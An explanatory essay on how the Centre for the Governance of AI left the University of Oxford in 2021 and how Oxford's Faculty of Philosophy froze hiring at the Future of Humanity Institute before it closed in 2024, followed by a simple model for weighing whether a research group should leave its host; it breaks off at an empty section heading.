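# Separating a research group from its host institute: the Centre for the Governance of AI and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

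## What it means for a research group to leave its host

Many research groups begin inside a larger institution, their *host*, which is the legal body that employs their staff and holds their money. Some later leave, taking their staff and programme of work, and become independent organisations. A group usually also has a *parent institute*, the research institute where it formed. People easily confuse the host with the parent, because a group deals with its parent every day and with its host mostly through paperwork. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left its host, the University of Oxford, in 2021. Its parent institute there, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), closed three years later.

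The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted nineteen years. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. They studied existential risks (events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), the effects of very capable AI, and ways of reasoning about things that have never happened. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member, the early institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. FHI attracted more money after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), including £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, and had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

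GovAI describes itself as the successor of two earlier groups, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe set up at FHI in 2017. Dafoe had been a professor at Yale working on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile. GovAI's present name and first research agenda date from 2018. It studies how governments, companies and other institutions should make decisions about AI, including what to regulate, how developers should behave, what states might agree on, and who gets access to computing power. The team grew into FHI's largest before it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, leads it now. The group had therefore already changed university and name before it left Oxford, while keeping its subject and some of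 its people.

### Group, institute, faculty, university

There were two organizational layers between GovAI and the body that employed its Oxford staff. The table shows, in simplified form, what each layer could do.

| Layer | In this case | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | GovAI | Identifies people it wants; cannot issue a contract | Proposes projects; spends what the layers above release |
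| Parent institute | FHI | Selects candidates, subject to faculty procedures | Seeks grants; has an account inside the faculty |
| Faculty | Faculty of Philosophy | Issues contracts with central authorisation; can stop hiring | Administers the accounts; can stop fundraising |
| University | University of Oxford | Is the legal employer | Submits applications, accepts awards, owns the income |

Of the layers in the table, only the University, in the bottom row, is a legal person. It has been a corporation since 1571, as the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure* explains. Its colleges are legally independent of it, but its faculties and research centres are part of it. These are grouped into four divisions, and faculty boards report to divisional boards, so strictly there was a fifth layer, the Humanities Division, between Philosophy and the central University. Sandberg places FHI's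 troubles at the faculty, so four layers are enough to follow them. The faculty regarded FHI as its own, and its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, listed the institute among its "major research centres, directed by professors of the Faculty".

The August 2023 version of the University of Oxford's financial regulations, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), counts all money due to the University as its income. This includes money that individuals receive because of their association with the University, unless it comes from an authorised outside appointment. In law, a grant goes to Oxford, although the funder may think of it as going to a particular team. Research groups must send every application for outside research funds through a central office, Research Services, which also negotiates the terms. The University reviews whether it should accept any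 award of £20,000 or more. The academic who manages a grant answers to the head of the budgetary unit for how the team spends it.

Similarly, a head of unit needs written authorisation from the central personnel office before issuing employment contracts. Contracts for externally funded staff may not run longer than the funding for their posts, except for certain open-ended contracts that the employer can terminate. A stop on fundraising therefore eventually causes a loss of staff, even if nobody intends it.

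FHI was especially exposed to this, partly by its own choice. It preferred contracts of two or three years, because dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible and its leaders wanted to take chances on unusual people. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of those it hired. That policy works well as long as an institute can recruit replacements. In an imaginary institute of 40 people, all on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 13 contracts would run out each year. If a higher level of administration blocked both renewals and new appointments, the institute would lose half its staff in eighteen months without dismissing anyone.

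So a group can be in danger even when its parent institute values it, has money for it and wants to hire for it. The obstruction can lie between the institute and the top of the university. In one of Sandberg's anecdotes, FHI's administrators needed 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account within the faculty, after the funder and the University had both approved it. The University had agreed and the institute was pressing for the money, so the delay arose somewhere between them. The anecdote comes from the aggrieved side and presumably describes a bad case, so it doesn't show what was typical.

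A research group also depends on its host institute to manage relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the University would receive its messages. Any team inside FHI bore the consequences. A team like GovAI could do good work and get on well with FHI, yet still suffer from a dispute between FHI and the University that it had not started and had little standing to settle.

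The upper layers also helped both FHI and GovAI. FHI's first money came through another part of Oxford, the interdisciplinary school that James Martin funded, and for years the institute grew alongside the faculty's centre for practical ethics. When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it thanked FHI and the University for "an excellent initial home", which seems sincere because so much of its early growth took place there.

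### What counts as a spin-out

In a *spin-out*, or separation, an existing group moves with its people and programme from its host into another legal body. Garfinkel, then GovAI's acting director, wrote in the group's annual report for 2021 that "we spun out from the University of Oxford".

Universities mostly use the term "spinout" for a company formed to sell an invention. The University of Oxford counts more than 300 such companies. The University claims various forms of intellectual property that its staff create under its regulations, and its chief financial officer manages its shareholdings in the companies, so it often remains a part-owner. A nonprofit that studies AI policy has no shares to offer, so the host loses a team, some grant income and some reputation without getting a stake in return. That may be one reason to expect less help from the host.

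A spin-out also differs from a series of resignations. After 2020, FHI lost its lead researchers and most of a promising junior cohort, many of whom went on to do well. People who leave separately keep their skills, but they tend to lose what they shared as a group, such as the weekly seminar, the half-finished joint project and the administrator who knows how the fellowship works.

A group leaving its host also differs from people at an existing organisation helping to found a new one, which adds research capacity without moving a group. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, for example, began in 2012 with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director, while FHI carried on with its own staff and agenda. Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes".

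GovAI fits the definition, though imperfectly. Its mission stayed the same, and its core research activities largely did too. But at the relaunch, Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, and GovAI worked from the same building as FHI. GovAI noted in its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, that most members of its wider community already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so a crisis at Oxford could threaten their collaboration but not their salaries.

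### Measuring what a group stands to lose

A research group that leaves its host needs another organisation to hold its money and employ its staff until its own legal body is ready. A *fiscal sponsor* is a charity that does this and takes legal responsibility for the group's work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same Oxford building, was GovAI's fiscal sponsor for a time.

*Capacity* is a group's ability to keep producing research and training people. It includes staff, money, working relations, programmes, reputation and know-how. GovAI's capacity includes its twice-yearly fellowship for junior researchers but not its published papers, because anyone can still read those whatever happens to the group.

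When an organisation closes, some of its capacity usually carries on elsewhere. The *survival share*, *s*, is the fraction that does, so closing a group with capacity *K* destroys (1 − *s*)*K*. If ten researchers lose their institute and six find posts where they continue the same work, *s* is 0.6 by headcount and the loss is equivalent to four researchers. Headcount probably overstates *s*, since the six may now work apart and without the programme that trained their successors. But *s* is seldom zero, so treating a closure as the loss of everything inside the organisation overstates what an early departure saved.

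The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the group had not left. For GovAI, the most obvious possibility is that the team would still have been inside FHI when the institute closed in April 2024. GovAI might also have left in 2022 instead of 2021, moved to another university, or shrunk so much under the hiring freeze that little remained to close. The faculty might conceivably have treated FHI differently if its largest team had stayed. How much GovAI benefited from leaving depends on how likely each of these unobserved outcomes was.

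### Why longtermists treat research groups as investments

Much of the interest in FHI's fate comes from longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future. Their starting point, as Sandberg describes it, is that on a view neutral about time, the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive now. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that if the future could contain a vast amount of value, a catastrophe that prevents it is far worse than a delay in reaching it, so lowering the risk of catastrophe should come first.

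Few people worked on the relevant research questions, at least until recently, so a small team could make up a large part of a whole field. Much of what such a team does is field-building: persuading other researchers that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organisations and directing money towards the subject. This work takes a long time to produce results. Sandberg writes of "investing" in neglected areas before they have settled methods or prestige, and concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than big funding. If that is right, most of a young group's value lies in work it has not done yet, and closing it loses far more than its current projects.

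FHI chose topics by counterfactual impact, meaning the difference its work made compared with what others would have done anyway. By the same test, a research group becomes less valuable as more organisations enter its field. In its closing statement, FHI took pride in the fact that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now pursue topics that once struggled at the margins of one philosophy department. Those organisations could also hire a closed group's staff or do its work instead. Sandberg also warns that organisations can lose their mission and go on consuming resources that others would use better. The harm from losing a group like GovAI would have depended largely on how replaceable it was at the time, and it was probably much harder to replace in 2018 than in 2024.

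A reader can reject longtermism and still accept most of this. GovAI now focuses its research on security threats from general-purpose AI, including existing ones. The argument that results come slowly and research teams are scarce applies to any young field that someone considers important.

### Survival, and survival because of leaving

GovAI has survived, and it still publishes research and runs fellowships under Garfinkel. Determining whether it survived because it left the Future of Humanity Institute requires comparing this outcome with what would have happened if it had stayed. Knowing that the group survived can make people careless about that comparison.

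A group that survives after leaving its host might also have survived if it had stayed. GovAI's researchers might have carried on together even if they had remained at FHI until it closed. Within a few years, their subject grew from a small team at FHI into a network of think tanks and institutes, and a group with their reputation could perhaps have found a new home even in 2024. But a team that cannot hire for three years while its field expands is likely to have shrunk by the closing date, and may have broken up. Leaving may also cause other groups to fold, if they run out of money after leaving a host that would have kept them going.

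GovAI decided to leave partly because its director could not hold an Oxford post while working at the AI company DeepMind. It made that decision more than two years before the faculty announced that it would not renew the last FHI contracts. Leaving may well have saved a good deal, but that would not show that anyone in 2021 foresaw the closure.

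## How the Future of Humanity Institute lost its ability to hire and then closed

Just before the pandemic, FHI had more staff and more money than ever before. About 40 people worked there, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors, and research meetings were standing room only. Four years later it closed with a large part of its biggest grant unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the decline. FHI could not use its money to hire staff because only the University could employ people, and the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped FHI from hiring.

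### A grant that depended on hiring

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and set aside further funds for recruiting staff. The award also covered up to eight graduate students and the Research Scholars Programme, which brought promising young researchers to FHI for two years.

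Open Philanthropy gave the exact ceiling as £13,428,434 over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that donated jointly with it, last updated the amounts in September 2019. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, worth about £9.5 million at the exchange rates of the time, and the remaining sum of roughly £4 million was conditional on successful hiring. This was a reasonable condition for a funder to set, but it tied FHI's income to how fast the faculty could process appointments.

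Sandberg says so much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed the freeze. Some of the money therefore apparently went unused even before the freeze. Nobody seems to have published the unspent sum. One commenter on Sandberg's report put FHI's reserves in 2020 at £10 million or more. That looks high for an institute that had been paying about 40 people, and the commenter seems to have inferred it from the size of the grants.

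Open Philanthropy kept supporting FHI during the freeze. Good Ventures reported that in 2021 it recommended another $3,121,861 over two years, through the University, for FHI's early-career programmes, although FHI could not take on new research scholars at the time. Perhaps the funder expected the freeze to end soon, or hoped the offer would help end it. An outsider who judged FHI by its grants would have thought it was doing well.

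### From the freeze to the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that the faculty had imposed a hiring freeze in 2020. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the freeze began late that year and came as a shock. FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception.

People then left faster than FHI could replace them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022. By then FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. GovAI's departure in 2021 accounts for part of that decline, so the hiring freeze alone did not cause all of it. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours, and seminars became less frequent. In 2022 FHI also lost the ability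 to update its website, so the mission statement it had posted in 2020, which called it a "unique world-leading research center", was never replaced.

To save the institute, senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the University, and handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of research. None of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk to tell him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed the following month.

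### What people could see by mid-2021

In the middle of 2021, a team inside FHI could see that the faculty had stopped most hiring and that FHI had money it could not spend. The three-year term of the 2018 award was almost over. The contract decision was still more than two years away, and the team could not have known that FHI would lose its website or that the University would suspend its director.

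Staff were also used to slow administration. One small grant had taken 308 emails, which they turned into a joke unit of work called "the Oxford". Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, confirmed the number in a comment on Sandberg's report and said he was the person who had dealt with the emails.

A more serious failure came in 2020. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money. The University found the grant too difficult to accept under its procedures, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Even a delay of months would have made the work useless.

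Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that in 2019 some staff listed threats to FHI's own existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some mentioned a hiring freeze. It is unclear whether they were predicting a freeze or already experiencing a milder one. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up.

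None of this made closure certain. The 308 emails were weak evidence that FHI was in danger, because academics also complain about paperwork at universities that keep their institutes for decades. The hiring freeze was stronger evidence, although many universities restricted hiring during the pandemic and this freeze might at first have looked temporary. The halt on fundraising is much harder to explain by the pandemic, because a university short of money has no obvious reason to turn away gifts. The combination was unusual enough that a team could reasonably have taken it as a judgement on FHI in particular.

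Such a team had reason to worry even without predicting the closure, because FHI's contracts were so short that the institute would have lost all its staff if the freeze had continued.

### Slow procedures and a decision to stop

Flynn said that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Other former staff mostly agreed, and everyone Ough interviewed from FHI believed that the faculty meant the freezes to throttle their work. There is good evidence of friction. Bostrom said the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, whereas FHI wanted to change direction quickly. Sandberg added that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and that the faculty's insistence on conventional academic credentials sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

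But slow procedures alone do not explain the freeze, because FHI had grown for fifteen years under much the same procedures. At some point somebody decided to stop that growth. The motive may have been hostility, or the faculty may have been unable to cope with an institute that had become larger than the faculty itself. According to Bostrom, the University told him that it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Sandberg's remark about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring supports this explanation, and he had no reason to make excuses for Oxford. A lack of capacity would also explain the stop on fundraising, because each new grant creates more posts to administer. It does not explain why nobody used some of a £13.3 million award to pay for more administrators.

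In the online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one commenter had heard that much of the trouble came from the expansion of GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme, which hired many junior people, and that the University disliked this. Another commenter replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story. If the rumour were right, GovAI's departure should have relieved some of the pressure, but the freeze continued for nearly three years afterwards. This suggests either that the number of junior staff was not the main problem or that relations were by then too bad to repair.

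### FHI's own part in the breakdown

Sandberg thinks FHI needed friendly "translators and bridgebuilders" who understood both sides if it was to avoid its mistakes in university politics. He also admits that FHI kept the informal structure of a small group after outgrowing it. Sandberg was one of FHI's most loyal members, so these admissions carry more weight than his complaints about the faculty.

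Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator, denied in the comments on Sandberg's report that the breakdown was one-sided. He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship probably contributed more than anything else to the outcome, and that the situation was fixable while he worked there. He left years before the freeze, so his account is better evidence of how the trouble began than of why the faculty finally acted.

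Many of the offences that Ough describes were trivial. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the required Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. A small faculty office might well have grown tired of this, especially from people who seemed to think themselves above such rules.

Two later episodes probably made FHI's bad relationship with the University worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. This used a donor to bypass the faculty, and staff told Ough that it was badly received. Then, after the freeze had begun, Cotton-Barratt sent Bostrom a resignation letter and shared it with colleagues and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead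 of relations with the University. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom estimated that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

Some of this followed from how Bostrom had designed FHI. He wanted to shield researchers from university demands so that they could think without distraction. He guarded his own time too, and by all accounts spent little of it on the faculty. The shielding probably helped FHI do original work, but it must also have left the institute with few friends among the philosophers when it needed them. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world.

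Ough compares FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with similar interests in the same faculty. It was more conventionally academic than FHI and outlasted it, although it has since closed too. An institute could therefore survive the faculty's procedures for at least some years, which counts against blaming the procedures alone, though the comparison is with only one institute.

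### Controversies that came after the freeze

Some press coverage gave a different impression. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the student newspaper Cherwell reported FHI's complaints about the faculty, but also dwelt on a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996 and on the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had backed the effective altruism movement. Bostrom published the email with an apology in January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in late 2022.

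Neither scandal can have caused a freeze that began in 2020. A commenter in another online thread, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, recalled being consulted for a review of FHI's position within Oxford before the email became public. The commenter said relations with the faculty and the University were already "highly dysfunctional".

The email could still have affected the closure. The University suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or work for FHI. His staff asked the University to clarify the institute's future, but one of them told Ough that it refused to discuss this with anyone but the director. FHI therefore had nobody who could negotiate for it for several months. In August 2023 the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The faculty announced the end of the contracts a few months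 later. Bostrom says that when he asked the University whether the email had played any part in the closure, it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it would have had little reason to tell him otherwise.

### The faculty's missing account

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from people who worked at FHI or sympathised with it. Several staff associate worsening relations with the arrival of the faculty chair who took office in 2018. The chair declined to comment to Ough. The University answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Its spokesperson told Cherwell the decision was difficult and thanked the research team, but neither statement gave a reason.

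The remaining evidence is indirect. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. The University's statement to Ough was warmer and recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field", though such praise is easy to give once an institute has closed. Ough notes in his book that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an interest in "big-picture thinking" about AI. He assumes that it was a replacement. The new lab makes it unlikely that the faculty objected to the subject itself. It also casts a little doubt on the explanation that the faculty lacked administrative capacity, though a new lab may be much easier to run than FHI was.

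One commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* defended the decision, arguing that FHI's later work blurred the line between research and activism, and cited its proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists recommend policies all the time, often more controversial ones. This exchange is about the closest the public discussion comes to a case for the faculty, and neither commenter claimed to speak for it.

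The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew a faculty that had little capacity to administer it and little affection for it, and that FHI's leaders neglected the relationship until the faculty lost patience. How much each cause mattered is uncertain without the faculty's records. The findings of the review would help most, but Oxford has not released them.

### Signs to check in another host

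A group inside another institute could look for these signs, roughly in order of how much each should worry it:

- The host blocks appointments that outside money would pay for. FHI could not spend a large part of its 2018 grant.
- The host stops fundraising as well as hiring. FHI faced both restrictions from 2020.
- Occasional exceptions take the place of an end date. FHI negotiated a few, but the freeze lasted more than three years.
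- Funders start using another route. Open Philanthropy sent $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK.
- Everyday business depends on a few exhausted people. Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days, and FHI's colleagues praised such efforts when, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, they should have fixed the cause.
- Staff privately name the host as a threat. FHI's did so in 2019, in a document that seems to have had little effect.

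## Why the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford in 2021

GovAI announced in June 2021 that it was leaving Oxford, about half a year after the freeze on FHI's hiring began. It attributed the move to a job offer to its director and did not mention the freeze. Three years later, Sandberg wrote in his history of FHI that the group had left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. If the job offer was instead the whole reason, GovAI escaped those restrictions partly by luck.

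### The offer from DeepMind

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI while an associate professor at Oxford. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company. According to GovAI, the University said that he could not hold a university post and an outside job at the same time, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford-affiliated research centre depended on this. In response, GovAI "opted to become an independent nonprofit".

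The University does not seem to have published its reasons for the refusal. Its regulations let staff take outside appointments with permission, so it may have judged this case individually rather than applied a flat rule. Dafoe's Oxford Martin School profile now lists him as a visiting fellow at Oxford while he directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. A visiting fellowship is a much looser tie than a professorship, which suggests that Oxford objected in 2021 to the terms of the arrangement more than to any link with DeepMind, unless it has changed its position since.

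After the refusal, Dafoe could have turned down the DeepMind job, or taken it alone while his colleagues carried on inside FHI, perhaps without calling themselves a centre. Something like the second option did happen for a time, since Garfinkel was still heading an AI governance team at FHI when GovAI relaunched. Oxford's decision meant that GovAI had to give up either its director or its Oxford status, but it does not explain why the group preferred to give up Oxford.

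GovAI gave two reasons for that preference. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit for people working on AI governance, mainly because a nonprofit would have much less administration and more room to expand, and most of its members already worked outside Oxford. A member of the team, replying to a reader worried about conflicts of interest, added that most of the new organisation's collaborators would probably be employed elsewhere. Such a network needs a university employer much less than FHI did. The chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that FHI's senior staff were reluctant to leave the University because they valued their association with it.

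GovAI probably also left Oxford to keep Dafoe. In June it planned for him to stay on as a co-leader alongside his DeepMind job, which Oxford would not have allowed. By the relaunch, however, he had become president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel was running the organisation as acting director.

### Sandberg's explanation

Sandberg writes in one passage that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and in another that it left "to escape the strictures of university bureaucracy", which blames Oxford as a whole rather than only the faculty. Each remark is half a sentence in a passage about how well GovAI did afterwards. He gives no evidence for either remark there, and neither passage mentions DeepMind.

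Sandberg had worked at FHI since 2006 and must have heard a good deal about why colleagues left. But he was not on GovAI's core team, and he was writing in 2024, just as the faculty closed FHI. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In hindsight, he could easily have come to see a departure with several causes as simply an escape from the faculty.

Some evidence from before the closure supports Sandberg's version. In March 2023 an anonymous critic of Nick Bostrom published *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, which argued that Bostrom's poor management had caused the hiring freeze, and that the freeze "contributed in part" to almost all of FHI's AI governance group switching to GovAI. The closure was still a year away, so knowledge of it cannot have influenced the critic. But the critic wanted Bostrom to resign, and so had a reason to list as many losses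 as possible. One commenter objected that outsiders had no easy way to check claims about FHI's internal affairs. Still, the claim that the freeze contributed "in part" is more modest than Sandberg's and easier to believe.

The best evidence comes from GovAI's annual report for 2021, in which Garfinkel called greater flexibility in "hiring, fundraising, operations management, and program development" a particularly significant result of leaving Oxford. The faculty had stopped both hiring and fundraising at FHI. GovAI used its new flexibility at once, advertising for a chief of staff and a research fellow when it relaunched, and Garfinkel reported that it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

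Garfinkel was describing a result of the move, not a motive for it. A small nonprofit can also hire more easily than a university team under Oxford's ordinary rules, even without a hiring freeze. But the team had spent months inside an institute that could not hire, so it probably foresaw that leaving would make hiring easier.

### What GovAI could say in public

GovAI still needed the University's cooperation when it published its June announcement. It expected five people from FHI, including Garfinkel and the philosopher Toby Ord, to have prominent roles in the new organisation, "pending university approval". Complaining publicly about the faculty then would have been foolish and would have made life harder for the colleagues who were staying behind. GovAI's silence about the freeze is therefore only weak evidence that the freeze played no part.

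GovAI also used the announcement to recruit from the effective altruism community, asking for help from people with skills in research, events, grantmaking and operations. These readers would want to hear about opportunities rather than a dispute with a philosophy faculty. The remark about "much lower administrative overhead" may be as close as GovAI could politely come to voicing Sandberg's complaint.

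The job offer is still a credible reason for the move. Dafoe did go to DeepMind, and GovAI would have gained little by inventing a refusal that Oxford could have denied. GovAI could much more easily have left out an awkward motive than made up an event.

The two explanations may overlap. GovAI wrote that it was responding to "constraints", and Sandberg wrote of "restrictions", among which he may have counted the refusal to give Dafoe a dual appointment. If the faculty made that decision, it was responsible for both the refusal and the freeze, and GovAI's account largely falls within Sandberg's. If the central University made it under a general policy, the refusal was largely unrelated to FHI's dispute with the faculty. GovAI attributed the decision only to "the university", which could mean either.

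### How the job offer and the freeze fit together

The job offer explains the timing well. When GovAI announced its departure, it was still setting up the organisation, forming a board and raising money. A group that had long planned to leave would probably have done more of this beforehand.

The freeze helps to explain why GovAI left instead of replacing Dafoe. GovAI had Garfinkel, but recruiting a senior political scientist from outside would have required an exception to the freeze, and FHI had found senior appointments from other disciplines nearly impossible even before the freeze. This explanation is an inference, since nobody from GovAI has described considering an outside search.

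GovAI might well have stayed at Oxford longer without the DeepMind offer. It had considered a nonprofit before and had worked under the freeze for several months without leaving. When it wrote of "standing up a nonprofit" to support the field, it could even have meant an extra organisation alongside the Oxford centre. If the offer had come without the freeze, GovAI might have left anyway, because its members would still have been scattered and Oxford's ordinary paperwork heavy. The freeze probably made leaving more attractive without deciding the matter. Bureaucracy was therefore probably one reason for the move, as Sandberg says, but probably not the only one, as he presents it.

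### When GovAI became independent

Sources give different dates for the departure, mostly because it took several months. The EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* says that GovAI became independent in June 2021, citing GovAI's website from that month, when the group had announced the change but not completed it. GovAI announced on its X account on 28 October 2021 that it was relaunching that day as a nonprofit. Its own short history gives only the year, 2021.

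Some later pages get the date wrong. According to Longterm Wiki, GovAI became independent "in 2023 when FHI closed", but FHI closed in April 2024. The confusion may have arisen because GovAI did not become a separate legal entity when it left Oxford. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* page describes a period when a charity called Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor. The charity's trustees had authority over GovAI, and GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations until GovAI finished registering as a charity. A writer who defined independence as legal independence could reasonably give a date after 2021, but not because of FHI's closure.

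GovAI relaunched almost two and a half years before FHI closed, so the closure did not force it out of Oxford.

### Whether anyone expected FHI to close

Neither GovAI in 2021 nor Sandberg in 2024 wrote that the group left because it expected FHI to close. A team can leave to escape a freeze it finds intolerable even if it expects its host to last for decades.

People's actions in 2021 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. GovAI and Garfinkel kept their ties to FHI at first, and Ord joined GovAI's advisory board but remained at FHI until the end. Keeping a university post takes little effort, though, and someone who feared FHI would close might have kept one while building an alternative. But GovAI's plans suggest that it wanted to grow. It intended to experiment for about two years, starting with a conference and student prizes and perhaps moving into grantmaking, and to drop whatever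 did not seem useful.

In March 2023, almost two years after GovAI had decided to leave, closure still looked like only one of several possible outcomes for FHI. One person who responded to the anonymous post about Bostrom suggested that a co-director might rescue the institute. Another thought that two years of a hiring freeze was long enough to wait for Bostrom to solve the problem. A longer comment urged him to close FHI himself and start something more independent if Oxford would not give it enough freedom. According to Ough, Ord said that FHI's death had been "over-determined", but he said this with hindsight, at the pub gathering that staff called FHI's wake.

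The public record suggests that GovAI left because its director had another job, Oxford would not accommodate him, and it expected more freedom as a nonprofit than within the faculty. As a side effect, the move protected GovAI from FHI's closure. The shared list of threats from 2019 shows that some people at FHI were already worried. GovAI's leaders may have known about the list, and may also have had unpublished fears of their own.

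### What a group copying GovAI should take from this

GovAI expected independence to be worth having even if FHI prospered. Its decision to leave therefore mostly didn't depend on predicting FHI's collapse, which made it much safer.

The difference can be put in terms of capacity. Let *b* be the net benefit of leaving if the host survives, counting all the costs of the move, and let *p* be the probability that the host closes. If the group stayed and the host closed, it would lose (1 − *s*)*K*, its capacity less the share that survives. Assuming that leaving would prevent that loss, the group should leave when

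*b* + *p*(1 − *s*)*K* > 0.

If *b* is positive, the group should leave however likely it thinks its host is to close. GovAI seems to have judged itself to be in this position. If *b* is negative, the group should leave only if it thinks closure is likely enough to outweigh the loss from moving. In the earlier example, a group of ten lost the equivalent of four researchers when its host closed. If such a group would lose the equivalent of one researcher over the same period by moving, it should leave only if it thinks the chance of closure is above 25%. Few people at FHI could have defended a figure like that in mid-2021, when the freeze might still have been temporary.

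GovAI's success is therefore poor evidence that research groups can tell when a host is about to fail. A group with most of its members on the university's payroll, or with funders who care about the university's name, could face the same freeze and reasonably decide to stay. Dafoe's job offer also forced GovAI to decide in 2021, a deadline most groups will not have. Without one, FHI's senior staff kept discussing ways out until the faculty decided for them.

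## Choosing between staying, a second base, a new host and independence

A group that distrusts its host has four options. It can stay and try to repair the relationship. It can set up a *second base*, an outside charity that supports the group while its staff remain where they are. It can look for a new host, perhaps another department of the same university, or it can become independent. There are examples of all four at Oxford.

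### Staying

The best reason to stay is that universities can do things charities cannot, such as awarding degrees. In 2018 FHI began funding doctoral (DPhil) students at Oxford. Sandberg recalls students from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Open Philanthropy later gave $939,263 for new DPhil positions. An independent GovAI could offer fellowships but not doctorates, and a student halfway through a thesis cannot easily follow a team out of the university.

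A university post can also help a researcher's career. Anderljung (2020), then GovAI's project manager, told a possible applicant in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that two years at FHI would prepare someone well for research elsewhere. He added that FHI's central staff supported many of GovAI's administrative tasks, though his own work still included budgets, grant reports, contracts, visas, a new office and the website. A group that leaves also has to take over the central staff's share of this work.

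Universities sometimes fund subjects that nobody else will. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School provided about 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016. The university's name also makes strange subjects look respectable. Bostrom joked about this in a 2018 poem that compared FHI's researchers to superheroes: "our spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". This protection matters most to a young group with an odd topic, and by 2021 AI governance was much less odd than it had been.

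Most of FHI stayed, which looked reasonable in the autumn of 2020. FHI was advertising for researchers at three levels of seniority, with a deadline of 19 October, and Anderljung expected it to have enough money to extend contracts for the next couple of years. He was right about the money, but the freeze began soon afterwards. A group that stays therefore needs some way to influence the people who approve its appointments.

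### A second base: the Future of Humanity Foundation

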